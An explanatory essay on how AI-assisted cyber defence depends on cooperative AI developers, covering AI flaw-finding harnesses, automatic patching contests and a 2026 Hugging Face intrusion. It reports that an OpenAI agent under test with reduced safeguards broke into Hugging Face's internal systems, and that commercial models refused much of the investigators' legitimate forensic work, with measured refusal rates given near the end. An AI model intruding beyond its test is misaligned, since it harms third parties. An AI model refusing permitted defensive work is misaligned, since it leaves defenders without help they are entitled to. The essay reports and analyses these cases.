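# How AI-assisted cyber defence depends on cooperative frontier AI developers

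## What would it mean for a defence not to need AI developers?

Cyber defence means keeping intruders out of computer systems and limiting the damage when they get in. Much of the work is finding and fixing software flaws before anyone abuses them, and watching networks for signs of intrusion. Specialists did this for decades with conventional scanning programs. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do part of it too. They are very well suited to finding flaws in source code, as Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) noted after Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced a model unusually skilled at it.

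Attackers can use the same AI skills as defenders. Licensing rules, mandatory tests and built-in filters act on the developer of a dangerous model, so they help only if the developer complies or a government can make it comply. A defender-side measure is a protection that potential victims or third parties put in place without acting on the developer whose AI causes the danger. Such measures are attractive because they don't need that developer's cooperation.

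### A water utility and a flaw

In an invented example, a water utility serves a town of thirty thousand people, and two technicians look after its computers. At night they adjust the pumps from home, using a remote-access program bought from a small software vendor. The program has a mistake in its login check, and someone who knew about it could bypass the check. A flaw that an outsider can abuse is called a vulnerability, and a working method of abusing it is called an exploit. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the vendor does not know about it, because the vendor has had zero days to repair it. The repair is called a patch, which the vendor writes and the technicians install.

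Real utilities are often like this. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University writes that small organisations run much of critical infrastructure, in which he includes water, and can't afford large security teams or the most talented people. He adds that the target of an attack need not be the organisation that defends against it, since software companies test their products and issue patches for everyone who uses them. In the example, the vendor does the decisive defensive work, and the utility mostly waits for it.

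Suppose a reckless developer releases a model that can find flaws like this one and write exploits for them. A reckless developer here means one that builds or releases dangerous AI without adequate precautions and will not cooperate with defenders. A criminal group then uses the model to attack water utilities. If the technicians installed the patch last week, the group's exploit fails because the flaw is gone. This is true wherever the developer is based, whatever it has signed, and however capable its next model is. In a commentary of June 2026, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, stressed that defenders can permanently remove a vulnerability, whereas attackers can only exploit it.

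A patch removes one flaw from the utility, but the program probably has others. Lohn describes a stronger fix. For some software, engineers can prove mathematically that it is secure. Even a superintelligent AI could not then break the software directly, though it could still attack the assumptions behind the proof, such as the reliability of the hardware. Patches and proofs are both lasting fixes because they remain whatever happens to the tools that produced them, and the reckless developer cannot block either.

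### Access, permission and lead

So far no AI has taken part in the defence, but someone had to find the flaw before the criminals did. Suppose the vendor found it with a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at the time) built by a company other than the reckless developer. The server's protection still doesn't depend on the reckless developer, but it does depend on the other company having built the model and let the vendor use it. It is easy to confuse independence from the reckless developer with independence from every developer, because the finished patch looks the same in both cases.

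A developer counts as cooperative here if it is willing to give defenders useful access to its models, for profit or any other reason. A very careful developer that locks its best model away from all outsiders is neither reckless nor cooperative. Its caution may keep a dangerous model out of criminal hands, but it doesn't help the vendor find flaws in the pump software.

A developer's control over its model depends on how it releases the model. A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud company, which can therefore refuse, limit or end anyone's access. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on their own machines. Developers also add safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or redirect risky requests. These safeguards are less reliable on open-weight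 models because small teams with the weights can often remove them cheaply, as *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out.

A vendor that uses another company's hosted model to hunt for flaws relies on access to the model, permission to use it for that work, and a lead over attackers. It can lose any one of these and still have the other two.

*Access* means that someone lets the defender use the model. Even if the model is superb and its safeguards allow all the vendor's requests, the vendor can't use it to examine the login code if the developer admits only large firms, or only firms from its own country. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reported that Anthropic restricted access in April 2026, when it kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public and gave it to roughly 50 organisations under Project Glasswing.

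*Permission* means that the safeguards allow the task. Say the vendor now has an account, and the model is better than anything the criminals have. An engineer submits the login code, asks whether a stranger could get past it, and asks for a demonstration, because a suspected flaw may be a false alarm. An attacker could word the request the same way, so the filters block it. The engineer moves on to other work, and the flaw stays in the product.

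*Lead* means that the defender's model is at least as good as the attacker's. Suppose this time that the vendor's account is open and the filters allow the review. The model checks the login code and reports no problems because it isn't capable enough to find the flaw. The criminals' stronger model finds it in an afternoon. A failure of lead is harder to notice than a refusal, because a refusal produces a message on the screen, while a clean report gives the vendor less reason to worry than before.

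Lohn's discussion of who might control advanced AI bears on all three. He writes that a provider could accept or reject clients, which is access, and could accept or reject particular requests, which is permission. But he adds that both kinds of control may be infeasible in practice with very many users and requests, which would help a vendor whom the developer had shut out, but also the criminals. He is more sceptical still about lead. A model that is better in every way may bring no benefit if the task is simple enough for an inferior one, and a cheap model may beat a more capable one where the number of attempts decides the contest. The reliance on lead therefore varies from flaw to flaw, since a subtle mistake in the login check might need a frontier model but a crude one does not.

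Another argument is that defenders don't need to be ahead of attackers in AI. The R Street Institute imagines a bank and an attacker using the same AI system to look for holes in the bank's software, and argues that the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code directly. This seems right for a bank that writes its own programs. But the water utility has no source code to scan, because its vendor holds the code. The utility therefore gets the advantage only if the vendor has the model and makes the effort to use it, and the technicians then install the vendor's updates.

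Defences also differ in how long they rely on the developer. To produce a patch, access, permission and lead all have to hold at the same time, but only during the search and repair. If the developer later closes the vendor's account, the patch stays in place. But if the utility pays for a monitoring service in which a hosted model checks the network's logs every night for traces of an intruder, access and permission have to hold every night, and the model has to keep up with intruders' methods as they change.

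Relying on an AI developer differs in important ways from the utility's existing reliance on its vendor, the maker of its operating system and the power company, although that reliance shows that a defence can be useful without being independent. An AI developer can refuse individual tasks according to its own view of the risk, which the maker of an installed operating system does not do. A flaw-finding model also loses a good part of its value when attackers get a better one, which is not true of an operating system. There may also be few alternative suppliers. Lohn thinks it possible that the most capable models will stay within one or a few organisations that restrict who can use them.

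### Where the hope came from

Much of the current enthusiasm for defences that need nobody's consent goes back to Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin distrusted plans to save the world that give a small group extreme power and hope it will use that power wisely. He instead proposed "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, especially those that work "without reliance on large centralized actors". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. One of his examples was Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep a very decentralised government under outside pressure.

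The cyber defences on Buterin's 2023 list were security chips inside phones, browsers that isolate applications from the rest of the machine, hardened operating systems, replacements for passwords, and cryptographic tools such as blockchains. None of these runs on an AI model, so none depends on a model supplier. Buterin warned that modern technology tends to route through choke points, whose operators can exclude particular people. He also mentioned the divide between those who can use ChatGPT and those who cannot, in a passage on enhancing the human mind, but he did not apply either point to AI-run defence.

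Six months later, Bernardi and colleagues stated this hope more precisely. They distinguish two ways to reduce harm from AI. Capability-modifying interventions change which AI systems exist, or who can use them and how. Adaptation changes the rest of society so that less harm follows, "holding fixed" which capabilities developers create and how these spread. They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to when it interrupts the harm. In the case of the water utility, avoidance would make the attack harder or less attractive to attempt, for instance through international agreements to prosecute such groups. Defence would make the attempted attack fail, as the patch does. Remedy would limit the consequences of a successful attack, with spare pumps and a rehearsed plan for restoring supply.

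Their case for adaptation rests partly on cost. They cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a company's claim two years later that it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. As training gets cheaper, more actors can build risky systems, some of them without safeguards or in countries that require none, and controls on AI development become less effective. Cheaper training is therefore another way reckless developers can emerge, and the case for adaptation is a good one against that threat.

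Bernardi and colleagues' recommendations introduce a reliance on cooperative developers. They want governments to give AI companies incentives to "develop and provide access to" AI systems for defence, and they hope that frontier systems will find and fix flaws faster than widely available systems can exploit them. They therefore address both access to frontier systems and the lead those systems have over widely available ones. They raise permission in a separate argument, that restricting a model's knowledge of virology could hinder scientists as well as terrorists, but do not extend the point to security engineers.

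Their scheme also contains a tension, because it classes decisions about who gets which AI system, and with how much access, as capability modification. A government that persuades a developer to give defenders a better model than everyone else, an arrangement called differential access, is therefore relying on the kind of measure that adaptation was supposed to do without. One possible reply is that adaptation holds fixed only the spread of the dangerous system, and the defenders' system is a different one. That reply is consistent in principle, but it is weaker when the same skill finds flaws for both defenders and attackers.

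In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin restated the aim as safety that does not assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", and listed cyber defence as the answer to an AI that tries to take over by hacking. He also thought it very likely that the most powerful models would be closed source, and guessed that a laptop will be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. Together these remarks imply that a defender who wants to depend on no developer must use tools about five years old. Buterin did not draw this conclusion. He used the five-year figure, a rule of thumb that could be well off, only to argue that regulation buys time. The safe future he describes includes an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's own device, which would give defenders access and largely remove the need for permission, but would not give them a lead.

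In 2026 Buterin made AI central to his plan for defence. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* (2026) reported his view that cybersecurity naturally favours defenders if they change how they build software. If AI can prove deep theorems, he argued, it can also prove that even a very complicated program is secure. An ordinary computer can check the finished proof, so the fix lasts. But Buterin now wants proofs that cover entire programs, where security teams used to settle for the critical parts. Writing those proofs takes a strong model, which somebody has to supply.

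By October, Buterin himself was raising the reliance on access. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had removed some attack-related material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 model. Buterin approved, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* (2026), because he thinks it much less serious to discriminate between uses than between users, and so would rather developers restrict permission than access. He fears a society in which credentials and nationality make some people second-, third- or fourth-class citizens in their access to models. His preference may not help the vendor's engineer, because a restriction on uses that applies equally to everyone blocks the engineer's request along with an attacker's.

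## How do AI models find and fix software flaws, and how much depends on the strongest model?

The vendor's engineer in the water-utility example gave a model one piece of login code and asked one question about it. That works when somebody already suspects where the flaw is, but checking all the code a company has written needs a different setup. Cloudflare, an American company whose network sits in front of millions of internet applications, describes one in detail in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its staff ran Claude Mythos Preview on more than fifty of the company's own repositories, where programmers keep a project's source code.

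### From a repository to a confirmed flaw

Cloudflare's staff first pointed an ordinary AI coding agent (a model that can open files and run commands on its own) at a repository and told it to look for vulnerabilities. The agent produced findings but missed most of the code. A model can only hold a limited amount of text at once. In a repository of a hundred thousand lines, one session might usefully cover a tenth of a percent of the code before reaching that limit and starting to lose earlier findings. An agent also pursues one idea at a time, while a large program needs thousands of narrow checks. The staff therefore built an eight-stage harness, which is the software around a model that divides the work, gives the model tools and checks its output.

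People pick the repositories. In the Recon stage, an agent reads each one from the top down, passes the subsystems to helper agents, and describes how to build the program, where outside data enters, and which parts trust which. The stage also produces a queue of tasks, which for the vendor's remote-access program should include the login check, because anybody on the internet can send data to that check.

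In the Hunt stage, each task pairs one type of attack with one place to look. Around fifty agents run at the same time, and each forms a hypothesis, for instance that the login check accepts a malformed user name. The agent writes a small program to trigger the suspected fault, then compiles and runs it in a scratch directory the harness provides. If the program doesn't trigger the fault, the agent uses the result to revise its hypothesis and tries again. Security engineers call a program that does trigger the fault a proof of concept.

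Models told to find bugs tend to report some whether or not the code has any, usually hedged with words like "possibly". Cloudflare also deliberately tunes its harness to over-report so that it misses fewer bugs. In the Validate stage, a separate agent therefore re-reads the code and tries to disprove each finding. This agent has a different prompt and cannot add findings of its own. Cloudflare found this far more effective than telling a single agent to be careful.

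The Gapfill stage requeues areas that the hunters only skimmed, because models drift towards the types of attack that have already worked. Dedupe merges findings with the same underlying cause, so that one mistake doesn't produce multiple reports.

Cloudflare considers the next stage, Trace, the most important. Many programs share libraries of ready-made code, and a flaw in a library is dangerous only where an outsider's data can reach it. For each program that uses a faulty library, an agent uses an index of all the repositories to follow the data through the code and decide whether an attacker could reach the flaw. If the vendor's program never passes outside data to the faulty function, the flaw does not currently endanger the utility. The Feedback stage turns each reachable flaw into new hunting tasks in the programs that expose it. In the last stage, Report, an agent writes up the finding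 in a fixed format, corrects any formatting errors and submits it to a database.

Then people take over again. They decide which findings are real and urgent, and repair the code under the company's normal procedure for vulnerabilities.

Cloudflare also ran other frontier models through the same harness, and they found a fair number of the same bugs. But they tended to spot an interesting bug, explain well why it mattered, and then leave open whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack and prove that the attack worked, so bugs that would normally sit unnoticed at the bottom of a to-do list became urgent. Cloudflare published no counts for the different models and considered a clean comparison difficult, so this is a practitioner's impression, but it is still useful evidence because all the models used the same harness. Staff also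 used Mythos Preview, the stronger model, to improve the harness itself.

### Ten thousand flaws, and one

*Project Glasswing* (2026), which Anthropic published on 22 May, reports that across the whole programme the company and its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each within a month. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, about 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

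The total of 10,000 is hard for outsiders to assess. The partners searched their own software, and Anthropic does not describe any independent check of the total or of whether the fifty organisations rated severity in the same way. Anthropic has a decent reason for giving few details, because the industry customarily keeps a new flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes early, so that users can update first. The Firefox figures are more informative because they compare two models, but the two releases contained different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

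Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects was better checked. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Specialists assessed 1,752 of those 6,202, with six independent security firms doing nearly all of the work and Anthropic doing the rest. They judged 1,587 to be real (90.6%) and confirmed the high or critical rating for 1,094 (62.4%). The model was usually right that a flaw existed but much less reliable about its severity. Anthropic projects from these rates that the scan has found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, which holds only if the assessed cases resemble the rest.

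Other outsiders tested how well the model could carry out attacks, rather than how many bugs it could find. Anthropic cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

The results were very different for curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet and runs in billions of phones, cars and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted the offer of a Mythos Preview scan, which somebody else with access to the model ran for him. Stenberg (2026) reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of checking, his security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated its severity low. Of the other four, three were false alarms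 about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also reported about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been mainly marketing, and he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But over the previous eight to ten months, those earlier tools, AI scanners from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more of those bugs were published vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledges that Mythos Preview could only find what these tools had left behind, and that it may do much better on other code.

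Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, credited curl's good condition to decades of relentless work but said that it still had security problems. The next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity (Arghire, 2026, *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*). AISLE's platform had found several of them, including one that dated from March 2001 and was therefore in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it. A nearly clean result from the strongest model is thus poor evidence that the code is clean. AISLE doesn't necessarily have a better model, since its platform may also run on a frontier model and curl's developers had been using it for months.

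The number of flaws a scan finds depends heavily on how thoroughly people have already searched the code. Stenberg expects any project that has never used AI scanners to find a huge number of flaws with Mythos Preview, or with many other current models. Anthropic has an incentive to stress what is special about its best model, but it agrees that publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. If nobody has ever scanned the pump software with AI, its vendor could probably get most of the early benefit from a model that anyone can buy. Lacking the strongest model would matter more later, once the easy flaws had been fixed.

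### Automatic patching

Fixing a flaw is a separate skill from finding one, and a large public competition has tested both. From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams' systems worked on it for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), or about four fifths of those they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%.

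The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches for them. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a later review of the competition's database, counts 25 flaws and 12 patches. The teams kept looking for flaws afterwards to compete for bonus prizes, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more vulnerabilities in important software, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

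DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be any single success: a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a verdict on a bug report, or a correct match between these. The $152 is therefore not the average cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 patches in DARPA's count (43 for planted flaws and 11 for real ones), although several teams often repaired the same flaw. Only $82,000 of the total was spent on language models, and the rest on ordinary computing.

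All seven systems called commercial models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the winner, Team Atlanta, also used an open-weight model that it had trained further for one part of the job. According to Zhang and colleagues, teams had little reason to try this because AI companies had donated credits for their commercial models, while training an open-weight model was expensive and uncertain.

However, the contest was a weak test of how much the strongest model matters. Zhang and colleagues tried basic methods on the same flaws, including fuzzing, a technique much older than language models that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing alone could find 34 of the 63 flaws. The researchers also gave two simple AI agents a proof of each flaw and asked for a patch. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and they correctly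 patched 31 and 33 flaws. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit the language models for most of that. But several systems crashed or stopped partway through, and a system that had reliably applied only the basic methods would have come in the top three. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, deliberately avoided the most expensive reasoning models and split the work into small, well-defined pieces for mid-tier models.

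More worryingly, human reviewers found that many patches that had passed every automatic check were wrong. The two simple agents produced patches for 53 and 57 flaws that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests, but 20 of the 53 and 26 of the 57 were incorrect. An agent might stop an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without fixing the cause. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The models cost about $340 in total, and the human checking took two person-weeks. Three of the finalists' systems did much better, with about 80% or more of their patches accepted, while two others had less than a third accepted. The better systems tested their patches against several proofs, ran more fuzzing afterwards or had a model review its failed attempts. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes than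 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is old by the standards of late 2026, but an automatic check that accepts a wrong patch will accept it whichever model wrote it.

Google DeepMind already uses an agent called CodeMender to patch software automatically. By its launch in October 2025, CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes in six months to open-source projects, including some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code (The Hacker News, 2025). It then ran on Google's Gemini Deep Think models. Google made it a commercial service in July 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, the default model is Gemini 3.5 Flash, and customers can choose other Gemini models to trade cost against speed and depth. Only governments and trusted partners can use Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version tuned for security work. Google also planned to let customers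 use other developers' frontier models later in the year.

That same month Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service, which has found tens of thousands of bugs in open-source software since 2016. Here a conventional program finds the flaw and a model repairs it. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing* that when a program crashes, OSS-Fuzz passes the details and the source code to CodeMender, which looks for the root cause and writes a patch. The system then tests in isolation whether the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still does its job. During the trial phase, Google's engineers also review the patches. The service covers only memory errors in programs written in C and C++. According to Kilian and Ingram, it still relies on fuzzing to find flaws because fuzzing raises almost no false alarms, and because scanning a large repository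 continuously with frontier models would cost more than most projects can afford.

### Why fixing lags behind finding

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws from its open-source scan to maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide what goes into it. The maintainers had patched 75 of these flaws. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

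The figure of 75 out of 530 somewhat overstates the lag, because most of the 90-day period for fixing the flaws still lay ahead and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches that maintainers did not announce. But Anthropic also describes real delays. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic or an outside firm had to reproduce it, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report. Some maintainers asked for the raw findings instead, and Anthropic sent them 1,129 bugs that no person had vetted.

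Anthropic also reports faster patching among business customers using its scanning tool, Claude Security. In the tool's first three weeks, Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available and less capable model, helped to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this was faster largely because the customers were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slow process of confidential reporting. The figure isn't strictly comparable with the open-source one, because the 2,100 are not all serious flaws. Even so, a weaker model led to far more finished repairs when its users had staff and authority over the code.

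The congestion also affects projects with experienced staff, such as curl. It had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, and every report it had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. Many such reports used to be nonsense, but since spring most have been accurate, so the team can't ignore them. In November, Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* described a single message in which Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote.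 By then the team had raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so the scanner's hit rate looks lower than it would have earlier in the year.

Stenberg describes his maintainers as overloaded and close to their limit. To cope with the flood of reports, the project stopped handling those of low and medium severity in private from 26 October and asked people to submit them on its public issue tracker, hoping that outsiders would help. He admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws, but he saw no way to avoid it.

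Testing takes time as well. According to Cloudflare, some security teams now aim to have a patch running within two hours of a flaw's announcement. If testing whether a patch breaks anything else takes a day, they can meet that target only by skipping the test. Cloudflare let the model write some patches, and a few fixed the bug but quietly broke something else that the code relied on. Cloudflare thinks companies would do better to design their systems so that a single flaw is less useful to an attacker.

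The patch still has to reach the people who need it. Until the water utility's technicians install it, their pumps may be more exposed than before, because anyone can learn from the published update where the flaw was. Stenberg has noticed that whenever curl announces a batch of fixes, many researchers feed them to their models to look for similar mistakes, and criminals can do the same.

### What a stronger model improves

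The strongest model helps most clearly with proving that a suspected flaw is real and with combining minor flaws into a serious attack. Cloudflare saw the biggest difference between models on these tasks, with the harness held constant. For this work, vendors do rely on a frontier developer. A vendor without access to the strongest model would have more trouble telling which of its small bugs are dangerous together. It would also need more staff time to review findings, because a finding with a working demonstration is easier to judge than a hedged description.

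Models also get better at forming hypotheses about where flaws might be, but less evenly. Many models will find plenty of flaws in neglected code, so the vendor needs a capable model but depends much less on having the best one. In one scan of curl, whose code is well maintained, the strongest model found little that was new, and another tool then found an old flaw it had missed. Repeated searches with different tools may help such projects as much as a single better model.

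It is less clear how much patch writing depends on the strongest model. Many of the wrong patches in Zhang and colleagues' study came from misunderstanding the cause of a crash, which a stronger model should do less often. But nobody has published a comparison for patch writing like the one Cloudflare made for finding flaws. Google made a Flash model, from its faster and cheaper line, the default for CodeMender, which suggests that it considers a mid-range model good enough for much of this work. CodeMender customers still depend on Google for the service, but not on Google's strongest model.

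Choosing the repositories, removing duplicates and filing reports depend mostly on people and on a good harness. Access to a better model doesn't shorten regression tests, give volunteer maintainers more time, or let the utility's technicians install updates before they can safely stop the pumps. Losing that access wouldn't change these limits either. A stronger model can slow these steps by adding to the queue of work.

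Attackers have an easier job. A criminal group needs to find a flaw and prove that it can be exploited, and these are the steps where a stronger model helps most. It has no maintainers to persuade and does not care whether the pump software still runs properly afterwards. A better model can therefore speed up a whole attack but only the first half of a repair.

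## What do defenders need from a model during an attack, and what happens when it refuses?

Some attackers will get in before defenders install the patch. Defenders then have to notice the intruders, find out what they have touched, and shut them out. They do this mostly by reading logs, the records that computers keep of logins, connections to other machines, programs started and files opened. Even the water utility's few machines could produce many thousands of log entries in a night, nearly all of them harmless.

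### From alerts to a reconstructed attack

Conventional monitoring software raises an alert when an event matches a fixed rule. Rules loose enough to catch an intruder also catch a lot of ordinary activity. A rule against logins at two in the morning would raise an alert every time a technician adjusted the pumps from home at that hour. Somebody therefore has to decide which alerts deserve attention, a task security teams call triage. A language model can do the first pass because it can read an alert together with its context, such as who logged in, from where, and what that person usually does at that hour. In IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos, the threat-research team of the networking company Cisco, describes the job as going through a massive amount of incoming data and picking out the anomalies.

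Models can also link weak signals. Suppose the utility's logs record a login from an unfamiliar address, a new user account ten minutes later, and then an unusually large transfer of files. Each has an innocent explanation, but together they look like a break-in.

Once the team knows it has an intruder, it has to reconstruct what happened. A model can put the recorded commands in order, group those that belong to the same step and explain what each one was for. The team gets a timeline and a list of the passwords and keys it must replace. It also gets indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file names to look for on its other machines. The reconstruction needs to be nearly complete, because one stolen password that nobody replaces may let the intruder back in.

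The model needs the raw material for this. It can't explain a script from a note that the intruder ran one, and intruders often disguise their code, so somebody has to decode it first. The investigator therefore submits real attack commands and malicious code and asks what they do. An attacker could send the same request, as with the vendor engineer's question about the login code. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how a "persistence mechanism" works, meaning a method for keeping access to a machine after the first break-in. An investigator needs the answer to remove the mechanism, but an attacker could use it to build one, and a filter that checks only the text has little basis for telling them apart.

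Security staff already use AI widely for this work, but they don't trust it with every task. The training organisation SANS surveyed 536 IT and security professionals in 2026 and found that 78% actively used generative AI in their security strategy, up from half the year before, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026). But 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, chiefly false alarms, trouble spotting new kinds of attack, and confident answers that were wrong. Two thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year. Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor who also investigates intrusions, said practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but far less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real.

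Defenders use models anyway because attackers have become faster. Bromiley described a case in which the intruder went from looking around the network to spreading through it within minutes. That stage is normally slow and manual, which gives defenders time to catch up. His team suspected that AI had written the intruder's scripts, but had no proof. If this pace becomes common, an analyst who has to go back to reading logs by hand will fall much further behind the attacker than before.

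### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs the main public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of its internal systems. The company published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a long technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July.

Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion with AI. It uses a language model to sort the alerts from its monitoring systems, and the correlation of several signals flagged the break-in. Vectra AI argues that this was the most transferable part of the incident, because the separate anomalies were just noise until the system linked them. Vectra sells detection software, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but Hugging Face's own account supports it on this point.

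Detection was not especially quick, though. The attacker's recovered actions run from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, according to the timeline summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The early actions took place on other companies' systems, but the agent then spread through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend had slowed the response, although the company does not say so. Even a model that sorts alerts well is of limited use if staff do not read the results promptly.

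The staff then had to explain a log of more than 17,000 events. They first submitted large volumes of the attacker's real commands and code to frontier models on commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. The disclosure did not name the models, but the later timeline did. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, and that they "refused a large part of that work". So the models did some of the analysis, but an investigation with large gaps is hard to act on.

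Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released only in mid-June (Fortune, 2026). It ran the model on its own machines and had analysis agents go through the whole log. These agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. During its counter-measures, the company had also recovered some of the attacking agent's logs from an outside machine that the agent had used as a base. The attacking agent had encrypted much of its code, and GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of it. The final reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 groups. Most of the actions had failed, but the company had to go through those too to establish that the intruder had accessed only five datasets of customer content.

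Hugging Face estimates that the AI-run analysis took hours, where ordinary practice would have taken days. That comparison doesn't measure the delay caused by the refusals, for which the company gives no figure. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. An investigator who uses a hosted model has to send that material to another firm while the break-in is still under way.

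At the time, Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it, and guessed that it was either a hosted model with bypassed safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The attacking models therefore had fewer restrictions than the commercial models Hugging Face first tried to use for its investigation. The models that refused to help came from a different developer, which was not involved in the attack.

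Few victims could have made the same switch. Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, and it has the staff and hardware to run one at short notice. The water utility, with its two technicians, has neither the staff nor the hardware, so it would depend on an outside firm having such a model ready. Hugging Face's main advice to other defenders is to choose, test and prepare one before an incident. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises teams not to assume their investigation tools will work on real attack material. A drill with harmless sample logs would probably not have revealed the problem.

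### How often models refuse defenders

Campbell and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI data company Scale AI, have measured refusals on a much larger number of requests. They analysed 2,390 exchanges, each a single question and answer, between students and language models during the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The three models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

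The models refused 12.2% of the requests, where a refusal includes any answer too vague to be useful. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate was highest for system hardening (43.8%), which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack, followed by malware analysis (34.3%), vulnerability assessment (22.7%) and incident response (18.9%).

The refusal rate for log analysis was zero, but that figure covers only requests that matched no other category. The researchers sorted requests by keyword into the first category that matched, and log analysis came last on the list, so a student's request for help with logs counted as something else if it mentioned malware or a breach. Hugging Face's logs were full of live attack code, so the zero doesn't necessarily contradict its experience.

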